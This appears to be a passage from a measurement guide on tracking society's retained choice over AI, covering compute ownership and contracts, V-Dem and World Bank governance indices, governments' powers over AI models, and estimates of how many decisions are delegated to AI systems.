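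The laboratories' share of the world's compute may rise quickly. Epoch illustrates this by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Epoch calls this illustration naive, and it is not a forecast. The two companies could sustain this growth only if the rest of the world accepted a shrinking share of the chips, and once they had used up the available supply, they could grow no faster than chip production.

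Evidence from later in 2026 is consistent with a rising share. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You reports that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. His *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Because a given amount of compute gets cheaper over time, the laboratories' compute has probably grown faster than their spending. If the two companies quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total grew 2.5 times a year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years. Other users may already be paying more as a result. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

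### Ask whose law applies and who supplies the chips

Ownership data gives a rough indication of which countries' laws apply to the world's compute. CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and the five largest owners are all American, and together they held about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%. The effective number of home countries is about 1.6 if none of the rest belongs to American companies, and 1.1 if all of it does.

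Both the owner's home country and the country where the data centre stands can regulate a chip. American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, but Epoch's ownership data doesn't record where chips are. The United States also restricts exports of leading chips that American companies design, which gives it some control over chips that no American owns.

That control is incomplete. Epoch estimates that buyers in mainland China smuggled in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips during 2024 and 2025. Adding those would raise the Chinese share from about 5% to between 7% and 13%. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which American rules allowed as of early 2026, but the US government could end that access by changing its rules.

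The supply chain is more concentrated at each earlier stage. Roughly 20 million H100e were in use or storage at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of them, and Google's TPUs made up nearly 4 million more. Nvidia's share was about 65% and Google's about 20%, with Amazon, AMD and Huawei dividing the rest, so the effective number of chip designers is about 2.1.

Nearly all the designers outside China rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips. If TSMC makes everything except Huawei's chips, which are less than about 5% of the total, the effective number of manufacturers is 1.1. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so the effective number of suppliers is one.

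Suppliers have less control over chips they have already delivered. TSMC cannot recall a chip from a data centre, and a laboratory that loses its supplier can keep using the chips it has. But the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, if an owner could buy nothing new, its share of world compute would fall to a third of its original level in one year and a ninth in two. Suppliers' control therefore takes effect slowly, though few buyers could escape it.

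Suppliers also influence who owns computing power. Epoch notes that Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies to keep a few large buyers from dominating its market. A fall in the ownership index might therefore reflect a decision by one dominant supplier.

### See what an owner can do, and what contracts prevent

An owner can refuse, reprice or switch off access, even for a customer whose models compete with its own, unless a contract prevents it.

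Anthropic's compute contracts are unusually well documented because the company had to describe them in its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the total for the named deals at roughly $800 billion. Most are firm commitments that last for years. The Google agreement, for example, commits Anthropic to at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach.

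The contract with SpaceXAI is looser. It is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month. You estimates Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or a little over $3 billion a month. By early 2027, a direct competitor could therefore withdraw, with 90 days' notice, capacity that costs about as much per month as all the compute and infrastructure Anthropic was using the previous summer.

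A fixed-term contract normally stops an owner from raising the price or withdrawing the capacity partway through. If the owner breaks the contract anyway, the customer will usually receive money rather than chips, which is little help if no other supplier has chips to spare. The contract also does not cover capacity the customer has not yet bought. A laboratory that quadruples its compute every year will want four times its current capacity in twelve months, so an owner can hold it back by declining to sell more.

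The same contracts limit the customer's freedom to change its plans. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, when its revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. If Anthropic decided to slow down, it would still owe the money. A long contract therefore protects a laboratory from its supplier but makes pausing more expensive.

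A company that buys computing power from many suppliers can still depend heavily on one chip design. Anthropic's deals involve Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and several others, but slightly more than half of their total value is for Google-designed TPUs, partly through leases from Broadcom. A problem with TPUs would affect several of those contracts at once.

### Judge which measure matters most

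Whose law applies bears more on retained choice than the other three measures do. A government can overrule the other three kinds of holder by ordering an owner to cut off a customer or keep serving one, forbidding a supplier to export, or making a laboratory stop using chips it has already paid for. It can act within days, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. Law is also the only one of the four that citizens can change by voting, at least where elections work, so it is the most plausible way for a society to reverse companies' choices.

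A hospital in Canada or a tax office in Kenya may depend on chips subject to American law, but Canadians and Kenyans don't elect the American government. If only a few governments have power over compute, people in other countries have few alternatives.

The effective number of governments is a poor indicator to track. It has probably been between one and two for years, and it would be the same whether the United States used its power well, badly or not at all. The differences would be in the government's ability and willingness to act and in the public's ability to hold it to account, which data on chips don't measure.

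Of the four figures, the leading laboratories' share of compute use is the best for tracking change. It clearly affects retained choice, because universities, governments and new companies could use the remaining compute to build alternatives. If the laboratories went from using under half of the world's compute to using 80%, anybody who wanted to build an alternative would have to compete with them for what was left. The intervals are wide, so a tracker should ignore changes of less than ten percentage points.

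The 71% ownership figure is a weaker guide, although it is the most precise and the easiest to quote. It would rise if Google bought more chips to rank advertisements, which would not change who can build or stop a frontier model. It would stay the same if owners could end every long-term contract at 90 days' notice, although the laboratories would then be much easier to shut down. A tracker that reports ownership should therefore also report notice periods wherever filings like Anthropic's allow it.

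## Read the indices of state capacity and democracy

When a government decides to drop an AI supplier or shut down a model, its officials' ability to carry out the decision depends on state capacity. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it has decided to do, such as collect taxes and enforce laws. Citizens also need a way to get the government to make the decisions they want. That takes elections that can remove a government, and courts, a legislature and a press that can check it between elections. Without these, a state with high capacity may change course to serve someone other than its citizens.

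### Read the two together

The United Arab Emirates and Timor-Leste show how widely state capacity and democracy can diverge. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy. For 2025, the UAE scores 0.08 and ranks 155th of 179 countries, while Timor-Leste scores 0.55 and ranks 54th.

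Measures of state capacity reverse the order. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators include a score for government effectiveness. In editions before the method changed in December 2025, the UAE usually ranked in about the top fifth of countries on that score and Timor-Leste in the bottom third.

Suppose the UAE and Timor-Leste both use an AI system to assess benefit claims, and it turns out to be unfair. The UAE has the officials and the money to replace it within months, but the people whose claims it rejected have almost no way to make their rulers do so. Voters in Timor-Leste can elect a party that promises to replace it, but the ministry may not have enough staff to keep that promise. Both countries have lost some retained choice, but an index of state capacity or democracy alone would show the loss in only one of them.

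The example also shows that a rise in state capacity makes the government's decisions easier to carry out, whoever they benefit, so the rise is not good or bad by itself. A tracker should therefore always report a democracy score beside any capacity score.

### Know what a V-Dem score contains

V-Dem builds most of its data from expert judgement. More than 4,200 experts have contributed, most of them academics. They answer detailed questions about a country, such as how much the government harasses journalists, usually on a scale with a few fixed levels. V-Dem aims for at least five experts on every question and combines their answers in four steps:

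1. A statistical model estimates how strict each expert is. If one expert gives a country 2 where colleagues give 3, and gives lower marks than colleagues everywhere else too, the model treats that 2 as closer to a 3.
2. The model estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to the erratic ones.
3. From the adjusted answers, it works out a range of plausible scores for the country in that year.
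4. V-Dem publishes the middle of that range as the score, with an interval that has a 68% chance of containing the true value.

Some experts also rate countries other than their own, which helps the model compare standards across borders.

This method handles disagreement between experts well, but not an error that they all make at the same time. If every expert became gloomier in the same year, the model would record a decline in democracy.

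V-Dem also warns in its codebook that scores can move when experts leave the project, even if nothing has changed in the country, so it advises against using any value based on three or fewer ratings. It recalculates the whole dataset every year and warns that comparing absolute values between versions can be misleading, so a tracker should take its entire series from one version.

### Work through the Liberal Democracy Index

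V-Dem's best-known measure, the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), combines two scores that each run from 0 to 1:

- E, the electoral score, covers free elections, the right to vote, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression.
- L, the liberal score, is the average of three things: equality before the law, judicial constraints on the executive and legislative constraints on the executive.

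V-Dem gives this formula:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Raising E to the power of 1.585 lowers every electoral score between 0 and 1. An E of 0.5 becomes 0.333, or one third. Take a country with that electoral score and strong courts, so that L is 0.9:

LDI = 0.25 × 0.333 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.083 + 0.225 + 0.150 = 0.458

The index is about 0.46. With the scores swapped, so that E is 0.9 and L is 0.5, it would be about 0.55, because good elections count for more than good courts. The last term in the formula multiplies the two scores and can contribute up to half of the maximum score, so a country can score at most 0.25 if either E or L is zero.

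E has a similar structure. Half of it is a weighted average of its five parts, and the other half is their product. If all five parts score 0.8, the average is 0.8 but the product is only 0.33, so E is 0.56. Modest weaknesses in several parts can therefore lower the score a good deal, and a score of 0.56 does not mean "56% democratic".

The formula comes from the 2025 codebook, but it reproduces the scores published in 2026 to within rounding. For Timor-Leste, E is 0.74 and L is 0.71, which gives 0.55.

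The formula also helps explain why the LDI of the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The country's electoral score, E, dropped from 0.84 to 0.74 over the same period. The formula implies that L was about 0.89 in 2024, and it was 0.75 in 2025. The LDI would have dropped to 0.66 if only L had fallen and to 0.65 if only E had fallen, so weaker checks on the executive (L) and a weaker electoral score each account for about half of the decline.

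### Decide whose democracy to average

In the latest V-Dem edition, which covers 2025, Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's people, and 87 democracies. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18. They conclude that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level.

That conclusion depends on the weights. The same country scores give different histories when larger or richer countries count for more:

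| Each country counts | Peak of the average LDI | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

None of these weights suits the AI transition very well. The governments with the most power over AI are those whose laws apply to the leading developers and their chips, and American companies owned about 78% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. In an average weighted by that ownership, the 0.18 fall in the US score would alone have caused a drop of about 0.14 in 2025 (0.78 × 0.18), whereas the plain country average fell by 0.002.

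It is simpler to follow the few countries that matter most, along with the uncertainty in their scores, than to use the average. The American score has a standard deviation of 0.054. If the 2024 score was about as uncertain, and the two errors were independent, the standard deviation of the change is about 0.076. The fall of 0.18 is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be noise. The gap between the United States and Timor-Leste is only 0.02, which is too small to tell which country's true score is higher.

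The components of the American score are more useful than the total. According to Nord and colleagues, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a hundred years. The freedom of expression score fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, while the election scores stayed stable. Voters can still replace the government, but Congress is less able to hold it to account between elections. That is a serious loss for AI, because the American government can take a model off the market in days and the next election may be years away.

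### Weigh the claim that experts exaggerate the decline

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy was declining worldwide. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, they set aside expert scores and looked at facts that anyone can check, such as how often incumbents lose elections, what share of the vote they win, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. These measures showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

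Little and Meng offered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept hearing that democracy was in trouble, and lowered countries' ratings for things they would once have overlooked. Or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that election results don't reveal, such as pressuring judges or newspaper owners. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a major decline through these methods, but they argued that the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

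Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal that year. They argued that countable events capture only part of democracy and miss much of what recent leaders have attacked. They also pointed out that "objective" data involve judgement too, since somebody has to decide whether a leader evaded a term limit or a journalist was killed for their work. In V-Dem's own data, they found little sign that experts had grown harsher over time.

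The dispute now extends to V-Dem's own researchers. In a commentary at the back of Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including Knutsen, stand by the data but call some of the report's conclusions about the global decline "overstated and lacking in nuance". They object to weighting by population, which lets a few very large countries drive the trend, and consider the cut-offs between autocracy and democracy arbitrary. They also note that the LDI scores of 175 of 179 countries didn't change significantly from 2024 to 2025.

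Their own breakdown partly reconciles the two sides. In countries that still hold elections, the average quality of those elections has stayed roughly flat over the last decade, much as Little and Meng would predict. The earliest declines are in freedom of expression and freedom of organisation, where experts have to use the most judgement. The number of countries run by elected officials has fallen more recently, mostly because of coups in the Sahel, Myanmar and Afghanistan, which can be identified without expert judgement.

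A tracker can therefore treat V-Dem's scores for elections and elected officials as fairly reliable, and check a fall in freedom of expression against events. If V-Dem reports that censorship has increased, there should be lawsuits, closures, new licensing rules or arrests. If the score falls for several years without such events, expert pessimism would be the most likely explanation. But countable measures shouldn't replace the expert scores entirely. An incumbent who has captured the courts and the press may keep winning elections by ordinary margins, so the results could look normal until voters try and fail to remove the government.

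### Use the World Bank's indicators for capacity

The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) also measure what people think, but they combine other organisations' data instead of recruiting their own experts. The World Bank merges 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by commercial analysts, into six separate scores (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Two of these roughly correspond to democracy and state capacity. Voice and Accountability covers people's ability to choose their government and hold it to account. Government Effectiveness covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policy-making, and the credibility of the government's decisions.

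The World Bank uses a statistical method called an unobserved components model. It treats each source's rating of a country as the true quality of governance plus an error, both on that source's own scale. The model puts all the sources on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. Each score comes with a margin of error, which shrinks as sources are added. In the standard form of the model, if every source's errors are as large as the real differences between countries, the standard error of a score is:

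1 / √(1 + number of sources)

The margin of error is 0.45 with four sources and 0.32 with nine, in units of the typical difference between countries. These figures assume that the sources' errors are independent. Analysts in different organisations read the same news and often each other's reports, so the real margins are probably wider.

The latest edition, published in December 2025, covers more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. The World Bank usually publishes an update each October. For a tracker, the most important change in this edition is the scale. Under the old method, the world average couldn't change from year to year, so a country could only rise or fall relative to others. If AI had weakened every government by the same amount, the old scores would not have changed. The new method lets the world average move and adds a scale from 0 to 100, anchored to a few benchmark countries.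 The World Bank recalculated the scores back to 1996, so an older copy needs the whole series replaced.

Unlike V-Dem's reports, the WGI include no overall assessment of the state of the world. Jiang and colleagues keep the six scores separate because many sources are used in several of them, which accounts for part of the correlation between the scores. If a tracker shows Government Effectiveness and Voice and Accountability falling together, the same few sources may be responsible for both declines.

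The World Bank describes the scores as "an initial lens" and says they are often too coarse for designing specific reforms. They can show that a government's general effectiveness has dropped, but finding out why takes further investigation.

### Treat the Hanson-Sigman estimates as a starting point

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) is the most direct attempt to measure state capacity alone. It identifies three dimensions of capacity: the ability to raise revenue, keep order by force, and administer policy. Hanson and Sigman chose 21 indicators of these dimensions and used a model that assumes a single hidden quantity, capacity, lies behind them all. The model estimates that quantity from how the indicators vary together. A country that collects taxes well usually has a competent civil service too, so evidence of one raises the estimate of the other.

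Hanson and Sigman's main result is their index, which gives a yearly estimate of state capacity for nearly every country from 1960 to 2015. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a catalogue entry from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, dates the last update to December 2020. In July 2026, Our World in Data (2026) was still distributing the first version, which covers 177 countries and ends in 2015, about seven years before ChatGPT's release.

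An estimate that old can't serve as a warning about AI, but it can still show which countries entered the AI transition with strong administrations, because capacity usually takes decades to build. For changes since 2015, the WGI score for Government Effectiveness is better.

### Test whether the indices fit the subject

All three datasets measure things that plausibly affect retained choice. A government that can collect taxes and enforce laws is more likely to be able to enforce a law about AI, and a government that answers to voters is more likely to pass the law they want. But the datasets measure government in general. None of their questions cover whether a government can understand, inspect or restrain AI systems, or whether its own officials depend on them. This leads to three kinds of misreading.

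AI can raise a capacity score while it reduces retained choice. Suppose a tax office hands its assessments to an AI system, collects more revenue and lets its experienced inspectors retire. Its measured ability to raise revenue goes up, as do the service ratings that feed into Government Effectiveness. But the office can no longer work without the system and may not be able to change supplier. Researchers on gradual disempowerment also worry about a state that draws most of its revenue from a few AI companies and needs its citizens less. That state would still score well on revenue.

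One of the six WGI scores, Regulatory Quality, may even fall when a government shows that it can restrain AI. It measures perceptions of whether a government can make policies and regulations "that promote private sector development". If a government forced AI companies to delay a dangerous model, the business people who answer the surveys might rate it lower.

Democracy scores can stay level while the content of democracy changes. A parliament could meet, investigate ministers and vote freely, but rely on one AI system to draft its bills, summarise the evidence and list the alternatives. If the system left certain options off its lists, no member would know, and V-Dem's experts would have no reason to lower the parliament's score for legislative constraints, because every formal check would still work.

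V-Dem could close some of this gap with new questions. Its dataset already includes 37 variables from a separate survey on politics and the internet, a precedent for adding a subject when technology makes it important. Experts could rate how far a legislature or ministry relies on AI systems that it couldn't replace within a year. Until V-Dem adds such questions, a tracker has to separately assess governments' capacity to deal with AI.

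### Count what a government can do about AI

A narrower measure would cover legal powers, technical staff, access to models and enforcement actions. The European Commission and the AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, are good test cases because they have different strengths.

| What to count | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
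| Legal powers over developers | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines | None of its own |
| Technical staff | Employs them in its AI Office, alongside lawyers and policy staff | Its core workforce |
| Access to models | Can require it by law | Depends on developers' agreement |
| Enforcement actions | Possible since August 2026 | Not its role |

#### Legal powers

The test of a state's capacity to govern AI is what officials may do without the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

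A tracker should count only powers in force and note which models they cover. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a simple "yes" for the EU would overstate what its powers now cover.

#### Access to models

Governments' access to AI models varies in depth and timing. Officials may be able to question a model through the interface customers use, test it without its safeguards, or examine its inner workings. They may get access months before release or on the same day as everybody else. A useful record would state the deepest access a government has had to each leading developer's newest model, and how long before release that access began.

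The UK government set up its institute in 2023. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart used voluntary access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The European Commission had no power to require such access at the time. But a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, most likely when it expects a model to fail the tests. Voluntary access should therefore count for less than access by right, even when it goes deeper today.

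#### Technical staff

Counting the regulator's staff who could evaluate a leading model without help from its developer would be better than using total headcount, which includes people who write guidance and organise meetings. It would also be better to report how many of these evaluators leave each year, because many could earn far more at the companies they inspect. A regulator can therefore lose its ability to understand AI while its budget and legal powers stay the same.

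The same record should include how much the evaluators themselves depend on AI. If an institute can test a company's model only by using that company's other models, its judgement is less independent than a reader would infer from its staff numbers.

#### Enforcement actions

Enforcement shows that a power works in practice, but the number of actions is hard to interpret. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be facing developers who obey the law, or it may be afraid to act. By early October 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only about two months, so its record is not yet very informative. A tracker could also count information requests and refusals, and measure the time between a regulator learning of a problem and acting on it.

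The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows why the four counts need to stay separate. The US government acted within days, but only after somebody told it about a way around the model's safeguards. In this case, the government was better able to restrain a model than to find out that the model needed restraining. Adding the four counts together would hide that weakness.

The case also shows the limits of measuring AI capacity alone. A government that can pull a model from the market within days can use that power to protect the public, to favour a friendly company or to punish a critical one. The count of enforcement actions would be the same for all three, so it is best read alongside V-Dem's scores for judicial and legislative constraints on the executive.

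The record should distinguish control over the use of AI from control over its development. The Commission can keep a model out of the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training the next one in the United States. Its power protects people in the EU from a particular product, but protects them much less from a technology that changes the world outside Europe and reaches them anyway.

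## Estimate the share of decisions delegated to AI

Delegation means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. A ministry can delegate most of its casework to an AI model even if it has the legal power to withdraw that model from the market. The natural measure of delegation is the share of all decisions that are delegated, but nobody publishes that figure for any country. Most of the data come from AI companies, which can see what people ask of their models but not the decisions people make without them.

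### Choose what to count and how to weight it

Suppose a retailer makes 10,000 refund decisions a year, worth $20 each, and 10 investment decisions, worth $5 million each. An AI system makes 9,900 of the refund decisions and none of the investment decisions. The retailer needs a day to undo a refund and two years to undo an investment.

| Weight | Delegated | All decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
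| Each decision counts once | 9,900 | 10,010 | 99% |
| Money at stake | $198,000 | $50.2 million | 0.4% |
| Days needed to undo the decision | 9,900 | 17,300 | 57% |

All three shares are correct. The retailer has delegated almost all of its decisions by count but only a small share by money. Weighting decisions by the days needed to undo them comes closest to measuring retained choice, but it treats 730 refunds as equal to one investment, even though the retailer can reverse refunds in any order and stop at any point. It would be better to sort decisions into bands by how long they take to reverse and report the share delegated in each band. This retailer delegates 99% of the decisions it can undo in a day and none of those that take years to undo.

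Weighting decisions by money also works poorly when the people affected don't control the budget. Ten thousand benefit claims of $600 each are negligible to a finance ministry, but any one of them may cover somebody's rent.

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of weight. A refund can count as one decision or as four (accepting the claim, setting the amount, picking the payment method and wording the reply). Software logs each step an AI system takes, but nobody logs a shop assistant's steps, so counting small steps as decisions inflates the AI share. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions made in August 2026 by its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. If 5,000 employees had each made 100 decisions a day for 20 working days, people would have made 10 million and the agents'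 share would be 99%, but a decision in the agents' log can be as small as a single action.

AI systems also make decisions that nobody made before. The retailer could have an AI system pick a different front page for each of a million visitors, which would push the AI share towards 100% even if the staff still made every decision they used to make. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objected that measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignore how AI changes what work a company does. According to a post on that blog, even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

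Economists measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A tracker could similarly fix a list of decisions, such as the 50 most consequential ones that hospitals make, and record every year who makes each one. The list would become outdated, as baskets do, so whoever revised it would have to track both the old and new lists for a year.

Using hours of work as the denominator seems simpler, but the result depends on whether agents' waiting time counts as work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents working interactively with the company's employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked, or 86% of the combined hours. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same study found agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours included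 this waiting, the agents were active for 1.2 hours per employee hour, and their share falls to 55%.

### Split each decision into stages

A decision is rarely a single event. Somebody raises the options, recommends one, chooses, carries out the choice and reviews it afterwards, and AI can take over any of these stages without the others. Take a benefits office that handles 1,000 claims:

| Stage | Who does it | AI share |
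|---|---|---|
| Raising options | The AI system lists the possible awards for every claim | 100% |
| Recommending | The AI system recommends an award for 900 claims | 90% |
| Choosing | The AI system settles 600 claims without an official | 60% |
| Carrying out | The AI system issues the payment or refusal for 950 claims | 95% |
| Reviewing | Officials hear all 40 appeals | 0% |

The office could truthfully report any of these figures. Most people would probably mean the 60%, but that is a minimum because officials may sign recommendations they haven't examined.

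The stages also affect different parts of retained choice. An AI system that proposes the options affects which ones are open, and one that handles appeals controls whether a decision can be reversed. Ranking offices only by how much of the choosing they delegate would therefore be misleading. An office that automates most choices but has officials hear every appeal may keep more control than one whose officials choose from an AI system's list and leave the appeals to it.

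Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has come closest to measuring the stages in real use. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as the goal, the approach and the test for calling the work finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit and how to write the code. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

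Anyone who wants one figure has to decide how the two kinds combine. Treating the averages as if they held in every session, Claude's overall share is 55% when there are equal numbers of planning and execution decisions:

(30% + 80%) / 2 = 55%

With nine execution decisions for each planning decision, it is 75%:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80% = 75%

If the planning decision then gets nine times the weight of an execution decision, because it sets the direction for the rest, the share is back at 55%, even though the sessions haven't changed.

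The study covers only sessions in which a person and Claude took turns. It excludes Claude Code running in automated pipelines, where people probably delegate most. Anthropic says these pipelines account for a substantial share of activity. Transcripts also don't include some of the most important decisions, such as a manager's decision to build the software, because these come before the session starts.

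### Follow the Economic Index through its changes of method

The longest public series is Anthropic's Economic Index, for which the company uses Claude to classify samples of conversations. It groups them into automation, where users hand over a task with little back-and-forth or only give feedback on the results, and augmentation, where they learn, refine a piece of work together with Claude or ask it to check their own. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for its Claude.ai assistant in the January edition:

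| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Tasks handed over with minimal back-and-forth (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In August, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, but three months later augmentation led again. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly use was moving towards automation. It suggested that new features, including file creation and memory across conversations, may have brought users back to working alongside Claude.

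Businesses that build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API) automate far more. Anthropic (2025) found automation patterns in 77% of API use in August 2025, and the share was still about three-quarters in November.

None of these measures the share of decisions delegated to AI. A task can be highly automated but leave Claude little to decide, as in Anthropic's example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. In the November data, chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API users did, although API use was much more automated. A company that has Claude copy totals from 100,000 receipts would raise the automation figure a good deal while giving up almost no judgement. But if someone discusses a divorce with Claude for an hour and then does what it suggests, the conversation could count as augmentation.

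Each API record also contains only a single prompt and response, with no link to earlier or later exchanges, so Anthropic can't see whether an employee checked the result before anyone acted on it.

Changes in method make the series harder to interpret. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic switched the model that classifies conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes the effect of such switches as modest, but the movements in the series are only four or five points. If the new model would have put automation in August at 46% instead of 49%, for example, the real fall by November would be one point, not four. Anthropic could correct for this by running both models on the same old conversations and publishing the difference, which would take little work as long as it still has them.

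The timing of the sample also matters, because two one-week samples could differ even if nobody had changed their habits. The earlier editions each drew on seven days of conversations, and the November sample ran from 13 to 20 November. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched to continuous sampling and found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations with the chat assistant and Cowork, its agent for office work, on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

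The June edition also compares products by autonomy, which Claude rates from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post took at least 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap persisted when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

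A difference of 0.37 in average autonomy is hard to turn into a quantity of delegation. It could mean that 37% of sessions moved up one level, or that about 9% moved from the bottom of the scale to the top, which would be far more worrying. The average would also rise if people moved from chat to Claude Code without changing how they used either product. For example, if Claude Code's share of sessions went from 20% to 50%, average autonomy would rise by 0.11 points (0.3 × 0.37). Anthropic could make delegation easier to track by publishing the share of sessions at each level, separately for each product.

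Between these two editions, Anthropic published one on usage in February 2026, which its *Economic Research* lists as the fifth. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had last updated the Index's own page on 26 June.

### Treat the AI research figure as a reading for one company

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic rates its research tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

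The headline depends on which level counts as delegation:

| Delegation starts at | What AI does | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, full autonomy | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution | 0% |

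At AL4, people still choose the problem. Of the five stages, Claude has taken over most of the carrying-out stage and part of the recommending stage, so the 26% figure overstates how far Anthropic has handed over the direction of its research.

The speed of the rise can also mislead, because the share of tasks above a threshold can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. If 25 of 100 tasks were just below the threshold between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, one modest improvement in the model could have moved all of them above it. The change is real, but a tracker shouldn't extend the trend to 100% in another year and a half.

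Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so it probably misses decisions that people make in spoken conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company believes other laboratories could reproduce the measure if third parties validated it.

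Outside checking has begun but is limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers outside the company can therefore do little to check how fast delegation is growing there.

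### Add other companies, surveys and registers

Data from other AI companies aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), sorted messages to OpenAI's assistant by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and the remaining 11% did neither. Ten rounds of refining a letter would count as producing something in OpenAI's scheme but as augmentation in Anthropic's, so the 40% isn't equivalent to the 45% automation share on Claude.ai. A tracker can follow either series over time, but subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a meaningful result.

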